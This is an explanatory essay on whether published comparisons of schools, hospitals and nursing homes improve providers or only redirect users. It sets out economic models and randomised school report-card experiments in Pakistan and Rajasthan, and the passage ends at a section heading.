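# Does publishing comparative performance information change providers, or only users' choices?

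## How a published comparison can improve a service

Governments, insurers and campaigning organisations publish scores for schools, hospitals, surgeons and nursing homes, and more recently for artificial intelligence companies. The practice goes back at least to Florence Nightingale's figures on hospital deaths in the nineteenth century. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that Nightingale foresaw the objections critics still raise: hospitals take in different kinds of patients, staff can manipulate the data, and mortality is only one outcome. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon, in 1989. In the 1990s the UK government introduced league tables of school examination results. In 2002 the US government opened Nursing Home Compare, a website with quality scores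 for more than 17,000 nursing homes. Werner, Polsky and Konetzka (2011) summarise its effects in *The Pay-Off on Nursing Home Report Cards*.

All of these are comparative reports, which score named providers on the same measures. A provider is the school, hospital, surgeon or company being scored. A user is whoever chooses or uses the provider, such as a parent, a patient or a business customer. A 2012 review by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, defined public reporting partly by whether a broad audience can get the data free or at nominal cost. The definition in *Evaluation of a new design solution*, a 2026 study of how to display hospital comparisons, adds that readers can identify each provider and that the data are collected systematically. A hospital's own brochure doesn't meet this definition, and neither does an anonymised table in a medical journal.

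An AI safety scorecard compares AI companies by grading how they handle the dangers of their own systems, including how they test a new model before release and what they disclose about the results. One example is the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

People who favour publication usually expect it to raise quality. The average quality that users receive could rise because users move to better providers or because providers improve. The difference matters most to people who never read the report. If a weak hospital improves, everyone who uses it benefits, but if the whole gain comes from users moving, a patient who stays there gets none of it and may even lose. Werner and colleagues worry that reporting could drain money from low-scoring nursing homes, which may serve more than their share of poor residents, and leave those homes less able to improve.

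### Splitting the gain in two

A little arithmetic makes the question exact. Give each provider a share of users, *s*, and a quality score, *q*. Average quality is the sum of share times quality over all providers. Its change after publication then splits into two parts:

change in average quality = Σ (old share × change in quality) + Σ (change in share × new quality)

The first sum is the within-provider change, or how much providers improved, holding each one's share of users fixed. The second sum is the effect of users moving between providers. For example, a town might have two hospitals that score 80 and 60 and each treat half the patients, so the average across patients is 70. After publication, the weaker hospital's score rises to 70 and the stronger one's share of patients grows to 60%.

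| | Old score | New score | Old share | New share | Within-provider part | Movement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger hospital | 80 | 80 | 50% | 60% | 0 | +8 |
| Weaker hospital | 60 | 70 | 50% | 40% | +5 | −7 |
| Town | 70 | 76 | 100% | 100% | +5 | +1 |

The average rises by 6 points, 5 from changes within providers and 1 from users moving between them. The total is 6 under any convention, but the split depends somewhat on which one is used. If you weight the change in quality by the new shares, and the change in shares by the old quality, you get 4 and 2, because a move away from the weaker hospital was worth more before that hospital improved.

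If the hospitals themselves don't improve, a very large share of patients has to switch to raise the average score much. With scores fixed at 80 and 60, the stronger hospital would need to treat 80% of the town's patients to bring the average up to 76, and few hospitals have enough spare beds for that.

Werner and colleagues report that care for short-stay patients in US nursing homes improved slightly after 2002, both because patients chose better homes and because homes improved their care.

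### What the scores measure

The arithmetic treats *q* as quality itself, but in practice *q* is only a measure of quality. A process measure records what the provider did, such as whether a nurse assessed a patient's pain. An outcome measure records what happened to the user, such as whether the patient was still in pain two weeks later. Process measures show staff something they can fix. Outcomes are what patients care about, but they depend partly on things the provider does not control.

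Risk adjustment tries to correct a provider's score for how hard its patients are to treat or its pupils to teach. Suppose 4 in 100 patients die at a hospital where 5 deaths were expected from their ages and illnesses. That hospital has done better than one where 3 in 100 die and 2 deaths were expected, although its raw death rate is higher.

Publishing scores can distort the adjustment for how ill patients are. Werner and colleagues found that after Nursing Home Compare opened, patients who arrived in pain became more likely to go to homes that scored well on pain control. This is sensible, but without adjustment it would lower the good homes' scores. They also found that recorded pain at admission fell by more than other patient characteristics could explain, which suggests that some homes were understating how ill their new patients were. This would be gaming, which means raising the published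 score without improving performance.

Tests and ratings use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average, and a gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle to about the 54th percentile.

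### Routes from a score to a better service

Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections Between Quality Measurement and Improvement*, described two pathways by which measurement can improve care, and most later work on health care starts from them. In the first, selection, people use the data to choose among competing providers. In the second, the provider changes how it delivers care. They thought neither worked reliably at the time, because the people who could choose lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use the data, and health care organisations lacked the capacity to lead change. On this view, better measurement will not be enough if nobody on either pathway can act on it.

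The two pathways correspond roughly to the two sums above. The second doesn't explain why a provider would try to improve its service. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, set out three possible mechanisms: market share, reputation and feedback.

Under the market-share mechanism, informed users reward good providers by choosing them. This can improve a service by two routes. Through selection, the service improves because users move to better-scoring providers. Through the threat of exit, a provider improves because it expects to lose users, even if few ever move.

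In the reputation route, a provider improves to protect its public image or its standing among peers. In the feedback route, a provider learns how it compares with others and wants to do better because of professional norms. Feedback doesn't require an audience, so if it were the only route, a confidential letter to the hospital would work as well as a newspaper supplement.

These motives overlap. Hibbard and colleagues point out that a hospital with a damaged reputation may later lose patients or referrals from doctors. It may also struggle to recruit nurses. So a manager who talks about reputation may also be thinking about market share.

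People in the same organisation may also react differently. *Effects of Public Reporting Programs* (Tobler and Stummer, 2022) uses a later scheme that divides providers' responses into three kinds. Managers may treat the scores as information and shift resources accordingly. The organisation may conform to outside expectations to keep its legitimacy and funding. Or professionals may press for change because their own standing is at stake. Most of the research on providers it reviewed concerned managers, with much less on the other two kinds of response, so there is little evidence on how a bad score affects, say, a senior surgeon.

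Two more routes depend on outside pressure. In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted customers who leave with customers who complain. Hirschman called complaint "voice" and included complaints to management, complaints to an authority above management, and general protest. Here, the voice route covers only pressure from users. The provider improves because users complain to it or press it, without leaving. In the oversight route, the provider improves because a regulator, funder, owner or superior acts on the score, which can happen without any complaints.

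Oversight matters especially where governments provide the service. In an ordinary market, a dissatisfied customer can refuse to buy again. For schools, clinics and water supply, Finance & Development (2003) describes a "long route" of accountability, in which citizens influence policymakers and policymakers influence providers. A published score could help at either step, by showing citizens how good their service is or showing policymakers which providers are failing.

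England's star ratings for hospitals and other health service organisations, which ran from 2001 to 2005, relied heavily on oversight. An earlier attempt at a market inside the National Health Service had failed partly because ministers, who were responsible for local access to care, could not let failing hospitals close. The ratings put pressure on managers instead. Organisations with no stars faced public shaming and their chief executives risked losing their jobs, while those with three stars won more autonomy. Bevan and Hamblin treat the scheme as evidence for the effect of reputation, but a chief executive who fears dismissal has a reason to act even without caring about press coverage. The effects of reputation and oversight therefore cannot be separated using the English case alone.

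### When few users switch

Providers can respond to a published comparison before users do. If hardly any parents change schools after a league table appears, market pressure may still have contributed to any improvement that followed.

Suppose the weaker of the two hospitals, afraid of losing patients over its score of 60, raises that score to 80 within a few months. Patients now have no reason to leave, and the shares stay at 50/50. The decomposition attributes all 10 points of the town's gain to within-provider change and none to movement, although fear of movement caused the entire gain. Observed switching is only what remains after providers have reacted, so a small movement term cannot show that competition was unimportant.

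If the threat of exit makes providers improve, those with more rivals should improve more. *Does Information Matter?* (Grabowski and Town, 2011) examined this in US nursing homes. Publication of the quality measures was generally unrelated to consumer demand or quality, but homes that faced greater competition improved more. This is consistent with the threat of exit but doesn't prove it, because a home with many neighbours also has more peers to be compared with, and may care more about its reputation for that reason.

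A provider has reason to fear losing users only if they have somewhere else to go and it loses something it values when they leave. *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (Werner, Konetzka and Polsky, 2016) found that after the US government condensed its nursing home measures into ratings of one to five stars, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. These are proportions of each home's existing share, so a one-star home with 10% of the local market would fall to about 9.2%.

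Publishing ratings may also prompt improvement among providers outside the ordinary market. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs 134 nursing homes within a large integrated health system, and their financial and market incentives differ from those of private homes. The department began publishing the homes' ratings in 2018, and *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting* (Davila, Mills and colleagues, 2021) found that improvement efforts increased afterwards. Private-sector competition is an unlikely explanation, but concern about reputation or pressure from the department could account for the increase.

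### Separating publicity from feedback

A public report gives a provider information about its own performance and makes that performance visible to others. If the provider then improves, either the information or the exposure could be the cause. Comparing it with providers that received neither cannot show which one caused the improvement.

A study can separate the effect of publicity from that of feedback by including a third group of hospitals, which receive their scores in private. Suppose that over two years quality rises by 6 points among publicly reported hospitals, 2 among hospitals with a private report and 1 among hospitals with no report. Of the 6 points, 1 would have happened anyway, feedback added 1 and publicity added 4. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) used these three groups to study Wisconsin hospitals in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement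 Efforts?*

Feedback could be powerful even if publicity adds to its effect, so Bevan and Hamblin go slightly too far in arguing that powerful feedback would make public and private reports equally effective. Measuring the effect of feedback therefore also requires the group with no report. The private and public reports must carry the same information, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in content. Any difference in effect between public and private reports combines selection, the threat of exit, reputation and voice, along with any action by overseers who read the published version. To separate these, researchers need other evidence, such as market shares or interviews with managers.

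The comparison is most reliable when researchers assign the reports at random. Often they cannot randomise individual providers, because parents and teachers at neighbouring schools also see a school's report. They can instead use cluster randomisation, which assigns reports at random to whole groups, such as villages or districts, as researchers in Pakistan did with school report cards.

Most reporting schemes were not introduced by lottery, so researchers turn to the next best methods, such as difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in places where a report appeared with the change over the same period in places where it did not. It assumes that the two sets of places would otherwise have changed in parallel. Grabowski and Town could make this kind of comparison because the nursing home measures appeared in a few pilot states before the rest.

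Regression discontinuity compares providers just above and just below a cut-off in the scoring. A nursing home that just earns a fourth star should differ very little from one that just misses it, so a later gap between them is probably due to the star. *Evaluating the Effects of Five-star Composite Ratings of Nursing Homes* used this method and found that homes with an extra star gained more admissions, most clearly between four and five stars and between one and two. The method measures the effect of a better rating on a provider, but not the effect of publication on all the rated providers together, because homes on both sides of the cut-off have had their scores published.

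## What economic models predict about providers' responses

In the simplest economic model, a provider cares only about profit and already knows how good its service is. It keeps improving the service until the next improvement would cost more than it would bring in. A published score can change the provider's behavior only by changing demand, meaning how many users the provider attracts, or expects to attract, at each level of quality.

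Suppose a heart surgeon earns $1,000 from each operation. The first one-point improvement in quality costs the surgeon $1,000, the second $2,000, the third $3,000 and so on, because the easy improvements come first. If each point attracts two more patients a year, it is worth $2,000, and the surgeon stops at two points. If a report card then makes quality easier to see, so that each point attracts five more patients, the surgeon continues to five points.

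If patients and the doctors who refer them ignore the report, each point still brings in two patients and the surgeon changes nothing. A confidential report would have no effect either, unless it revealed an easy improvement that the surgeon had missed.

When US states began publishing death rates for heart surgery, measured quality generally improved, but researchers found little change in which surgeons patients used. This is hard to square with the prediction that providers improve because patients switch, although the threat of losing patients could still explain the improvement. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, proposed a different explanation, which does not assume that surgeons care only about money.

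### Surgeons who compare themselves with their peers

Kolstad's surgeon values profit but also values performing well relative to a reference group of other surgeons. Write *q* for the surgeon's quality, *N(q)* for the number of patients that quality attracts, *p* for the fixed payment per operation, *c(q)* for cost, and *v(q)* for the satisfaction of doing well by comparison, which economists call intrinsic utility. The surgeon chooses the quality that makes this total as large as possible:

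p × N(q) − c(q) + v(q)

At the best choice,

p × N′(q) + v′(q) = c′(q)

where the prime mark means the change that comes from a little more quality. In words, marginal revenue from quality plus marginal intrinsic utility equals marginal cost. For a surgeon who cares only about money, *v′* is zero and the profit-only model returns.

A report can raise marginal revenue by showing patients which surgeons are better, or raise marginal intrinsic utility by showing surgeons where they stand. In the example above, suppose that demand doesn't respond, so a point of quality is still worth $2,000 in fees, but the surgeon can now see progress against colleagues and values each point of it at $3,000. The surgeon again stops at five points, the same improvement that demand produced, so we can't tell from the size of an improvement whether the report raised marginal revenue or marginal intrinsic utility.

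A report can change surgeons' intrinsic motivation because they cannot easily judge their own work. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year and usually loses six patients may lose four the next year because of greater skill, luck or easier patients. In Kolstad's model, a surgeon with no information about peers can't distinguish improvement from noise, and so gets no extra satisfaction from improving. The surgeon may still enjoy the job, but behaviour depends on how much satisfaction rises with quality, not on its overall level. For the same reason, a perfectly altruistic surgeon who already does everything possible for patients would not respond to a report card unless the information changed how much satisfaction the surgeon got from doing better.

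A report can also weaken some surgeons' motive to improve if they already have a rough idea of their standing. Surgeons who only want to avoid being the worst may relax on learning that several colleagues are worse, while those who want to be the best may try harder on learning that they are close to the top. The model allows both reactions and doesn't predict which will dominate.

Kolstad estimated that Pennsylvania surgeons' intrinsic response was about four times as large as their response to profit. "Intrinsic" here covers every reward other than money, including the wish to rank well in a published table, which psychologists would call extrinsic. The estimate therefore combines the feedback route with part of the reputation route. If private pride drives the response, publication matters less, and surgeons may need more clinical detail than a simplified public report gives them. But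 a detailed private report could have less effect than expected if surgeons mostly care who else sees the ranking.

### Prices that guarantee quality

The surgeons in Kolstad's paper cannot set their own prices, but private schools usually can, and this changes the predictions. *Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017) uses a model of a market where schools set their own prices to interpret an experiment with school report cards in Pakistani villages. The model builds on *Prices as Signals of Product Quality* (Wolinsky, 1983), in which each price signals one level of quality.

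Parents cannot observe a school's quality directly, but they pick up clues from their children's work or the school's own tests. A high fee suggests a good school, so a poor school could charge the high fee and save the cost of good teaching. Let *D* be the chance that a parent detects that such a school is poor and takes the child elsewhere.

An honest good school earns p − c(high) on each pupil. A cheating school keeps only a fraction 1 − D of its pupils but earns p − c(low) on each of those. Honesty pays if

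p − c(high) ≥ (1 − D) × [p − c(low)]

which rearranges to

p ≥ c(low) + [c(high) − c(low)] / D

With costs of 100 for high quality and 60 for low, the minimum price depends on detection as follows.

| Chance of detection, D | Minimum high-quality price | Honest profit per pupil | Cheating profit per original pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 260 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
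| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A school loses its profit on any pupil who leaves, so the price must exceed cost for that loss to deter cheating. When cheating is hard to detect, the mark-up must be large. At the minimum price that deters cheating, the threat of losing pupils keeps schools honest, so no pupils actually leave.

A report card raises *D*. If *D* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the minimum price of a good school falls from 140 to 110, while a poor school that charges its cost of 60 has no mark-up to cut. Prices should therefore fall most at good providers. The fuller version of the model, which has many levels of quality, makes the same prediction because every school charges some mark-up but better schools charge a larger one.

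Quality should rise mainly at poor providers. In the example, the extra fee for a good school falls from 80 to 50, so a parent willing to pay up to 60 more for better teaching would switch from the poor school to the good one after the report. This gives poor schools a reason to improve. Schools that were already good may improve a little, stay the same or even decline, depending on how many parents value quality highly. The predicted combination of better teaching and lower fees is unusual, but Andrabi and colleagues found it in the villages they studied.

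The prediction depends on the market's starting point, however. If parents can detect very little about quality, the mark-up needed to keep schools honest may be so high that too few parents will pay it, and good and poor schools end up charging the same. A report card would then create a reward for quality where none existed. Andrabi and colleagues give the example of restaurants, where a cleaner kitchen did not bring in more money before hygiene grades were introduced. To know which prediction applies, a researcher has to check whether better providers charged more before the report came out.

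Where a regulator fixes the price, as for many hospitals, the same condition gives a minimum level of detection instead. At a fixed price of 120, with the costs above, honesty pays only if *D* is at least 40/60, or about two-thirds. Profit alone would therefore not sustain high quality if a report raised detection from 0.3 to only 0.5.

Public schools in the Pakistani villages charge no fees and don't maximise profit, so the price condition cannot explain what they do. Andrabi and colleagues suggest that parents' complaints could influence these schools. A published score gives parents something verifiable to complain about. Whether the school improves depends on whether parents can complain, how much complaints bother teachers and head teachers, and whether improving is easier for them than responding some other way.

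### Why providers don't all publish their own scores

If good providers benefit when users can recognise them, they have a reason to disclose their quality themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under strong assumptions, nobody else has to publish a comparison.

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may be vague about it but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. The buyer takes a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, even a monopolist does best by disclosing the exact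 number.

When there are several providers, disclosure starts with the best and spreads down to the weaker ones, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four hospitals have quality scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60. If none of them publishes its score, patients assume each has the average, 75. The best hospital therefore publishes its 90. Patients now assume 70 for the rest, so the hospital with 80 publishes. The assumed score drops to 65, the hospital with 70 publishes, and only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. A law requiring publication would then add costs without giving patients any new information.

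In practice, many providers don't publish their performance. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the prediction that providers will disclose voluntarily, and several often fail in health care and education. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If publishing costs a hospital the equivalent of eight points, a hospital that scores 70 won't publish just to avoid being assumed to score 65, and the two weaker hospitals' scores stay hidden. Another is that users notice when a provider doesn't publish and draw the right conclusion, but many patients believe their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes.

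The argument also requires that providers know their own quality and that users know they do. The version in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explicitly requires that buyers be able to detect when a salesman is withholding information. If some hospitals have never measured their infection rates, a hospital that knows its rate is bad can withhold it and pass for one of them.

Even good providers sometimes prefer not to publish their performance. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed that clearer information can make customers more willing to switch, which intensifies price competition until all the competing firms earn less. Both high-quality and low-quality firms may then withhold information, even when disclosing it is free. Dranove and Jin add that a teaching hospital with no spare beds gains little by advertising its results, and that a provider with a good score this year may worry about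 having to publish a worse one next year.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest, much as a hospital brochure does. A comparative report removes this choice by using the same measures for every provider. It should add most where unravelling has failed, and very little where providers already disclose fully and users understand them.

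### Effort moves towards what the report measures

Using the same measures for everyone creates a different problem, because most providers do many things and a report covers only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the test doesn't cover.

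In their model, how burdensome the worker finds effort depends on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks. A stronger reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

A provider's score can rise while its service gets worse. Suppose a teacher has 100 hours to divide between tested and untested skills. Each has diminishing returns, so let its value to pupils be the square root of the hours spent on it.

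| | Tested hours | Untested hours | Tested value | Untested value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| After, same total hours | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| After, with 20 more hours | 90 | 30 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 15.0 |

The published test scores are the same in both "after" rows, so they can't be used alone to tell whether pupils gained or lost overall. Pupils lose if the teacher only moves hours to what is tested, and gain if publishing the scores also leads the teacher to put in enough extra effort.

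Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about pay, but their reasoning also applies to publication if a better score brings more users, a better reputation or a safer job for the manager. Stronger consequences draw more effort toward what is measured. This shift in effort differs from gaming because pupils do get better at the tested skills. The paper also mentions a clear case of gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating.

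The way a report combines its measures also affects how providers respond. Dranove and Jin give the example of health insurers that publish average ratings from their members. An insurer can raise its average by improving preventive care, which many members use, while spending little on cancer care, which affects few members but matters far more to them.

### The steps between publication and response

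All these models assume that the information reaches somebody who can use it. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined this assumption in eight US disclosure policies, including nutrition labels and school report cards. They describe a cycle of six steps, which the restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County illustrate:

1. The county requires restaurants to display their inspection grades.
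2. A grade of A, B or C appears in the window.
3. A diner sees it and understands it.
4. The diner eats somewhere else.
5. The owner notices the lost business and connects it with the grade.
6. The owner cleans up the kitchen.

The cycle works only if diners notice the grade and act on it, and owners notice and respond. If each of these four steps has a 0.7 probability, independent of the others, the cycle works about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

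For users to act on information, it has to help with something they want, be available when and where they make the choice, and be easy to understand. Restaurant grades meet these conditions well, but reports of medical errors meet them poorly, partly because hospital stays are often unplanned and insurance limits where patients can go. For providers to respond, managers must care about users' reactions, be able to detect them, and interpret them correctly. A hospital may have no way to learn that patients stayed away because of its error rate. A car maker may understand why sales fell and still need three or four years to redesign the car. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, the published version of this argument, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) call the combination of user and provider conditions double-sided embeddedness, and consider it the most important condition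 for success.

They also distinguish between changing behaviour and achieving the intended aim. A nutrition label that leads shoppers to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat has changed behaviour without lowering the risk of heart disease.

The cycle accounts less well for providers who respond without waiting for users. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out, and that food companies launched healthier products before labels became compulsory. They interpret this as managers predicting how customers, employees or investors will react, so their explanation still depends on users. The cycle doesn't account at all for a surgeon who improves out of professional pride.

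### Results that would separate the models

Each model makes at least one prediction that real reporting schemes can contradict.

| Model | Distinct prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Providers respond where they could lose users, and a private report has little effect | Clear improvement after a private report, or among providers with no users to lose |
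| Intrinsic motivation | Providers respond to news about their own standing even if demand doesn't change | Providers that learn something new about themselves improve no more than others |
| Price as a guarantee | Where prices already followed quality, they fall most at good providers, and quality rises mainly at poor ones | The price gap between good and poor providers widens |
| Unravelling | Providers that stay silent are the worst ones, and compulsory publication tells users nothing new | Many good providers stay silent, or users learn a lot from a compulsory report |
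| Multitask | Measured work improves at the expense of unmeasured work, more so when the stakes are high | Unmeasured work improves just as much |
| Disclosure cycle | Little changes unless users can act on the score and providers notice or foresee their response | Providers improve although they neither see nor expect any response from users |

Supporters of publication often cite improvement among the worst-scoring providers, but this does little to show which of these models is right. The price model predicts it, and the profit-only and intrinsic models can both explain it. Scores can also improve when the provider hasn't changed, because a hospital may rank at the bottom partly through an unlucky year, and its next score will probably be better with or without a report. Comparing such hospitals with others that started equally low but had no published score rules out that explanation.

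## Randomised experiments with school report cards

Researchers in Pakistan, India and the United States have given parents or schools new information about pupils' learning, choosing by lottery who received it. The Pakistan experiment is the most useful for separating pupils' movement between schools from improvement within them, because Andrabi and colleagues tracked both whether children changed schools and whether schools changed what they did.

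### Report cards in 112 Pakistani villages

The researchers randomly selected 112 villages in three districts of Punjab from those with at least one private school. These villages had 823 schools with primary classes, or about seven each. A typical village had four public schools, which were free and taught boys and girls separately, and three private schools, which taught them together. Private schools charged about 1,200 rupees a year, then roughly $20, and set their fees with little government regulation. Children rarely went to school outside their own village, so each village was close to a self-contained market.

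In 2004 the researchers tested about 12,000 third-grade children in English, mathematics and Urdu. They then chose 56 of the villages by lottery to receive report cards. The first page of each card gave the child's scores and showed which fifth of all tested children the child was in. The second page listed every school in the village, with its average scores, the fifth it ranked in and the number of children tested.

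Parents and schools received the cards at a meeting in the school. Only 37% of adults in the average village could read, and the RISE Programme, an education research programme, says organisers explained the scores at the meetings because many parents were illiterate. The organisers only explained the figures and did not propose or discuss any plan of action, so any improvement in the schools was not due to a campaign telling parents what to demand.

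The experiment's design favoured improvement by schools over switching by parents. The meetings took place in September 2004, but most children who change schools do so when the new school year starts in April, so schools had about seven months to respond. The researchers also told parents and schools that they would repeat the exercise a year later. A school that improved could therefore expect parents to find out, and parents had a reason to give a weak school more time. More children might have switched if the cards had been handed out in March with no promise of a second round.

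Parents learned from the cards. They had already tended to give higher ratings to schools with higher test scores, and a year later their ratings followed scores more closely in villages with cards than in villages without them. The average rating didn't change, which suggests that parents had misjudged particular schools but had not been too generous or too harsh overall.

### Scores rose and few children moved

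After a year, average test scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher in the villages with report cards, which means children there learned 42% more over the year than children elsewhere. Private school fees were 17% lower. Primary enrolment was 3.2 percentage points higher, from a base of about 71%, mostly because more children started school. The whole exercise, including the testing, cost about $1 per child.

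Almost all of the gain occurred within schools rather than through children moving to better ones. The share of tested children who switched schools was 0.9 percentage points higher in the villages with cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scores rose by 0.109 standard deviations among all children tested in both years, and by 0.113 among those who stayed in the same school.

This comparison could be biased, because the cards may have affected which children stayed. Andrabi and colleagues calculated that children who switched would have had to gain at least 2.25 standard deviations to explain the result, an implausibly large gain.

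The results behind the averages vary widely by type of school. The researchers counted a school as high-scoring if it started above the 60th percentile of schools.

| School type at the start | Test scores (standard deviations) | Yearly fee (rupees) | Primary pupils per school | Chance of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring private | +0.31 | −43 (n.s.) | −4.5 (n.s.) | +12.5 points |
| High-scoring private | −0.05 (n.s.) | −337 | −0.6 (n.s.) | +1.4 points (n.s.) |
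| Public | +0.09 | No fee | +5.0 | Rarely close |

*Effects of the report cards after one year. "n.s." marks estimates that could easily be chance.*

A gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move the median pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The gain at public schools was smaller and just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The pattern of fees and scores at private schools fits the model in which prices serve as a guarantee of quality.

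About six more low-scoring private schools closed than would have without the cards. The researchers counted children under the school they had attended at the start, so the 0.31 figure includes some who had moved elsewhere after their school closed. Closures also explain the fall in enrolment at low-scoring private schools, since those that stayed open kept their pupils.

Schools changed some of their practices. Low-scoring private schools cut breaks by about 12 minutes a day (the average across all schools was 33 minutes) and used the time for teaching. Public schools had slightly better-qualified teachers. Parents spent no more time or money on their children's education, so extra help at home is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

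### Exit, complaint or feedback

The private schools had good reason to fear losing pupils. The median school made a profit of about 14,580 rupees a year, roughly what its owner could have earned by teaching. At the average fee, losing five pupils would cut that profit by about 5,900 rupees, or 40%, if the school's costs stayed the same. So the threat of pupils leaving could be strong even though few children moved.

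The results in more competitive villages are consistent with this. Where enrolment was spread more evenly across schools, low-scoring private schools gained 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 where a few schools dominated. Public schools, which had no profits at stake, improved about as much in both kinds of village. But the estimates for private schools are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance, and competition could also work through reputation, as with the nursing homes.

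Provincial officials made most decisions about staffing, pay and promotion at public schools, so parents had little formal power over teachers. As evidence that parents pressed these schools to improve (the voice route), Andrabi and colleagues rely on an index of contact between parents and schools, which rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

The index combines whether a parent had ever met the child's teacher, whether the parent could recall the teacher's name, and what the parent knew or thought of the teacher's involvement. These are modest signs of engagement, although a third of parents had never met the teacher before the experiment. The index doesn't show that any parent complained. It rose more, by 0.38 standard deviations, at low-scoring private schools, where parents could press the school and threaten to leave. The experiment can't show how much the pressure and the threat of leaving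 each contributed.

Feedback to the schools is harder to rule out as an explanation. Schools received the cards too, and a head teacher who learned that the school was the worst of seven might have tried harder out of pride. Andrabi and colleagues argue against this explanation because fees fell. They reason that fees should have risen along with quality if the cards had only told schools how to do better.

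Fees fell mainly at the good schools, while quality rose at the weak ones, which weakens the argument. Before the experiment, a private school that scored one standard deviation higher charged about 369 rupees more. At that rate, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations would have allowed the weak schools to charge about 114 rupees more. Their fees fell by an estimated 43 rupees instead, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 216 to a rise of about 131. Feedback could still account for part of the improvement at these schools.

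The card also told parents how their own child was doing. A World Bank commentary on the experiment distinguishes this information from school comparisons because it can lead parents to push their children harder, without any change in the school. This explanation is unlikely in Pakistan, where effort at home did not increase. Separating the remaining explanations would require an experiment that varied who received the comparison.

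### Varying who received the comparison in Rajasthan

In *Improving Learning Outcomes through Information Provision*, Afridi, Barooah and Somanathan (2017) reported an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They tested 5,157 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils in 159 public and private schools across 72 villages. They then used a lottery to assign village councils, each covering three or four villages, to one of four kinds of report card or to none.

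| Group | What parents received | What schools received | Raw gain in private schools (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's results only | Child's scores and rank in class | Nothing | +0.12 |
| School's own results added | Child's scores and rank in class | The school's own averages | +0.14 |
| Comparison for schools | Child's scores and rank in class | Own averages and those of every school in the council area | −0.02 |
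| Comparison for both | Child's scores and rank in class, and a chart of every pupil in the area, coloured by school | Own averages and those of every school in the council area | +0.10 |

*The last column is the change in pupils' scores over about a year, minus the change in the villages without cards.*

Surveyors took the cards to the homes of 1,499 pupils and explained them there. They also gave the school cards to head teachers. There were no public meetings, and the surveyors did not tell parents or schools that they would return to test the pupils again.

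Afridi and colleagues found that private school pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations when both parents and schools had the comparison, after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores and for differences between schools and villages. They found no significant gain among private school pupils in the other three groups. Public school pupils did not gain in any group.

The most informative contrast for the main question is between the two groups in which schools could compare themselves with their neighbours. Private schools improved only where parents also saw the comparison, and Afridi (2018), in *Providing information on school quality in a dysfunctional public education system*, reports that the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. This is evidence that private schools respond to publicity rather than to feedback alone, at least in a market where parents can take their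 fees elsewhere.

However, this evidence is fairly fragile. The group in which both sides had the comparison contained only ten private schools. By the final round, 42% of the pupils had dropped out of the study, and weaker pupils were more likely to leave. When the researchers reweighted the results to correct for this, all four kinds of card produced significant gains in private schools, with the largest where both sides had the comparison. The raw gains in the table also show a much less clear pattern than the adjusted ones, with private school pupils gaining about as much when parents saw only their own child's results as when everyone saw all the results.

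The design also cannot show what happens when only schools are informed, because parents in every group received at least their own child's results. It also had no group in which parents received the comparison but schools did not. In the journal version, *Improving learning outcomes through information provision*, Afridi, Barooah and Somanathan (2018) stress the value of common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the rankings and knows that the other does too. That is plausible, since field staff found that most schools knew what parents had been told, but showing parents the comparison might have worked just as well if schools had received nothing.

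### Did the Rajasthan pupils move, or did their schools improve?

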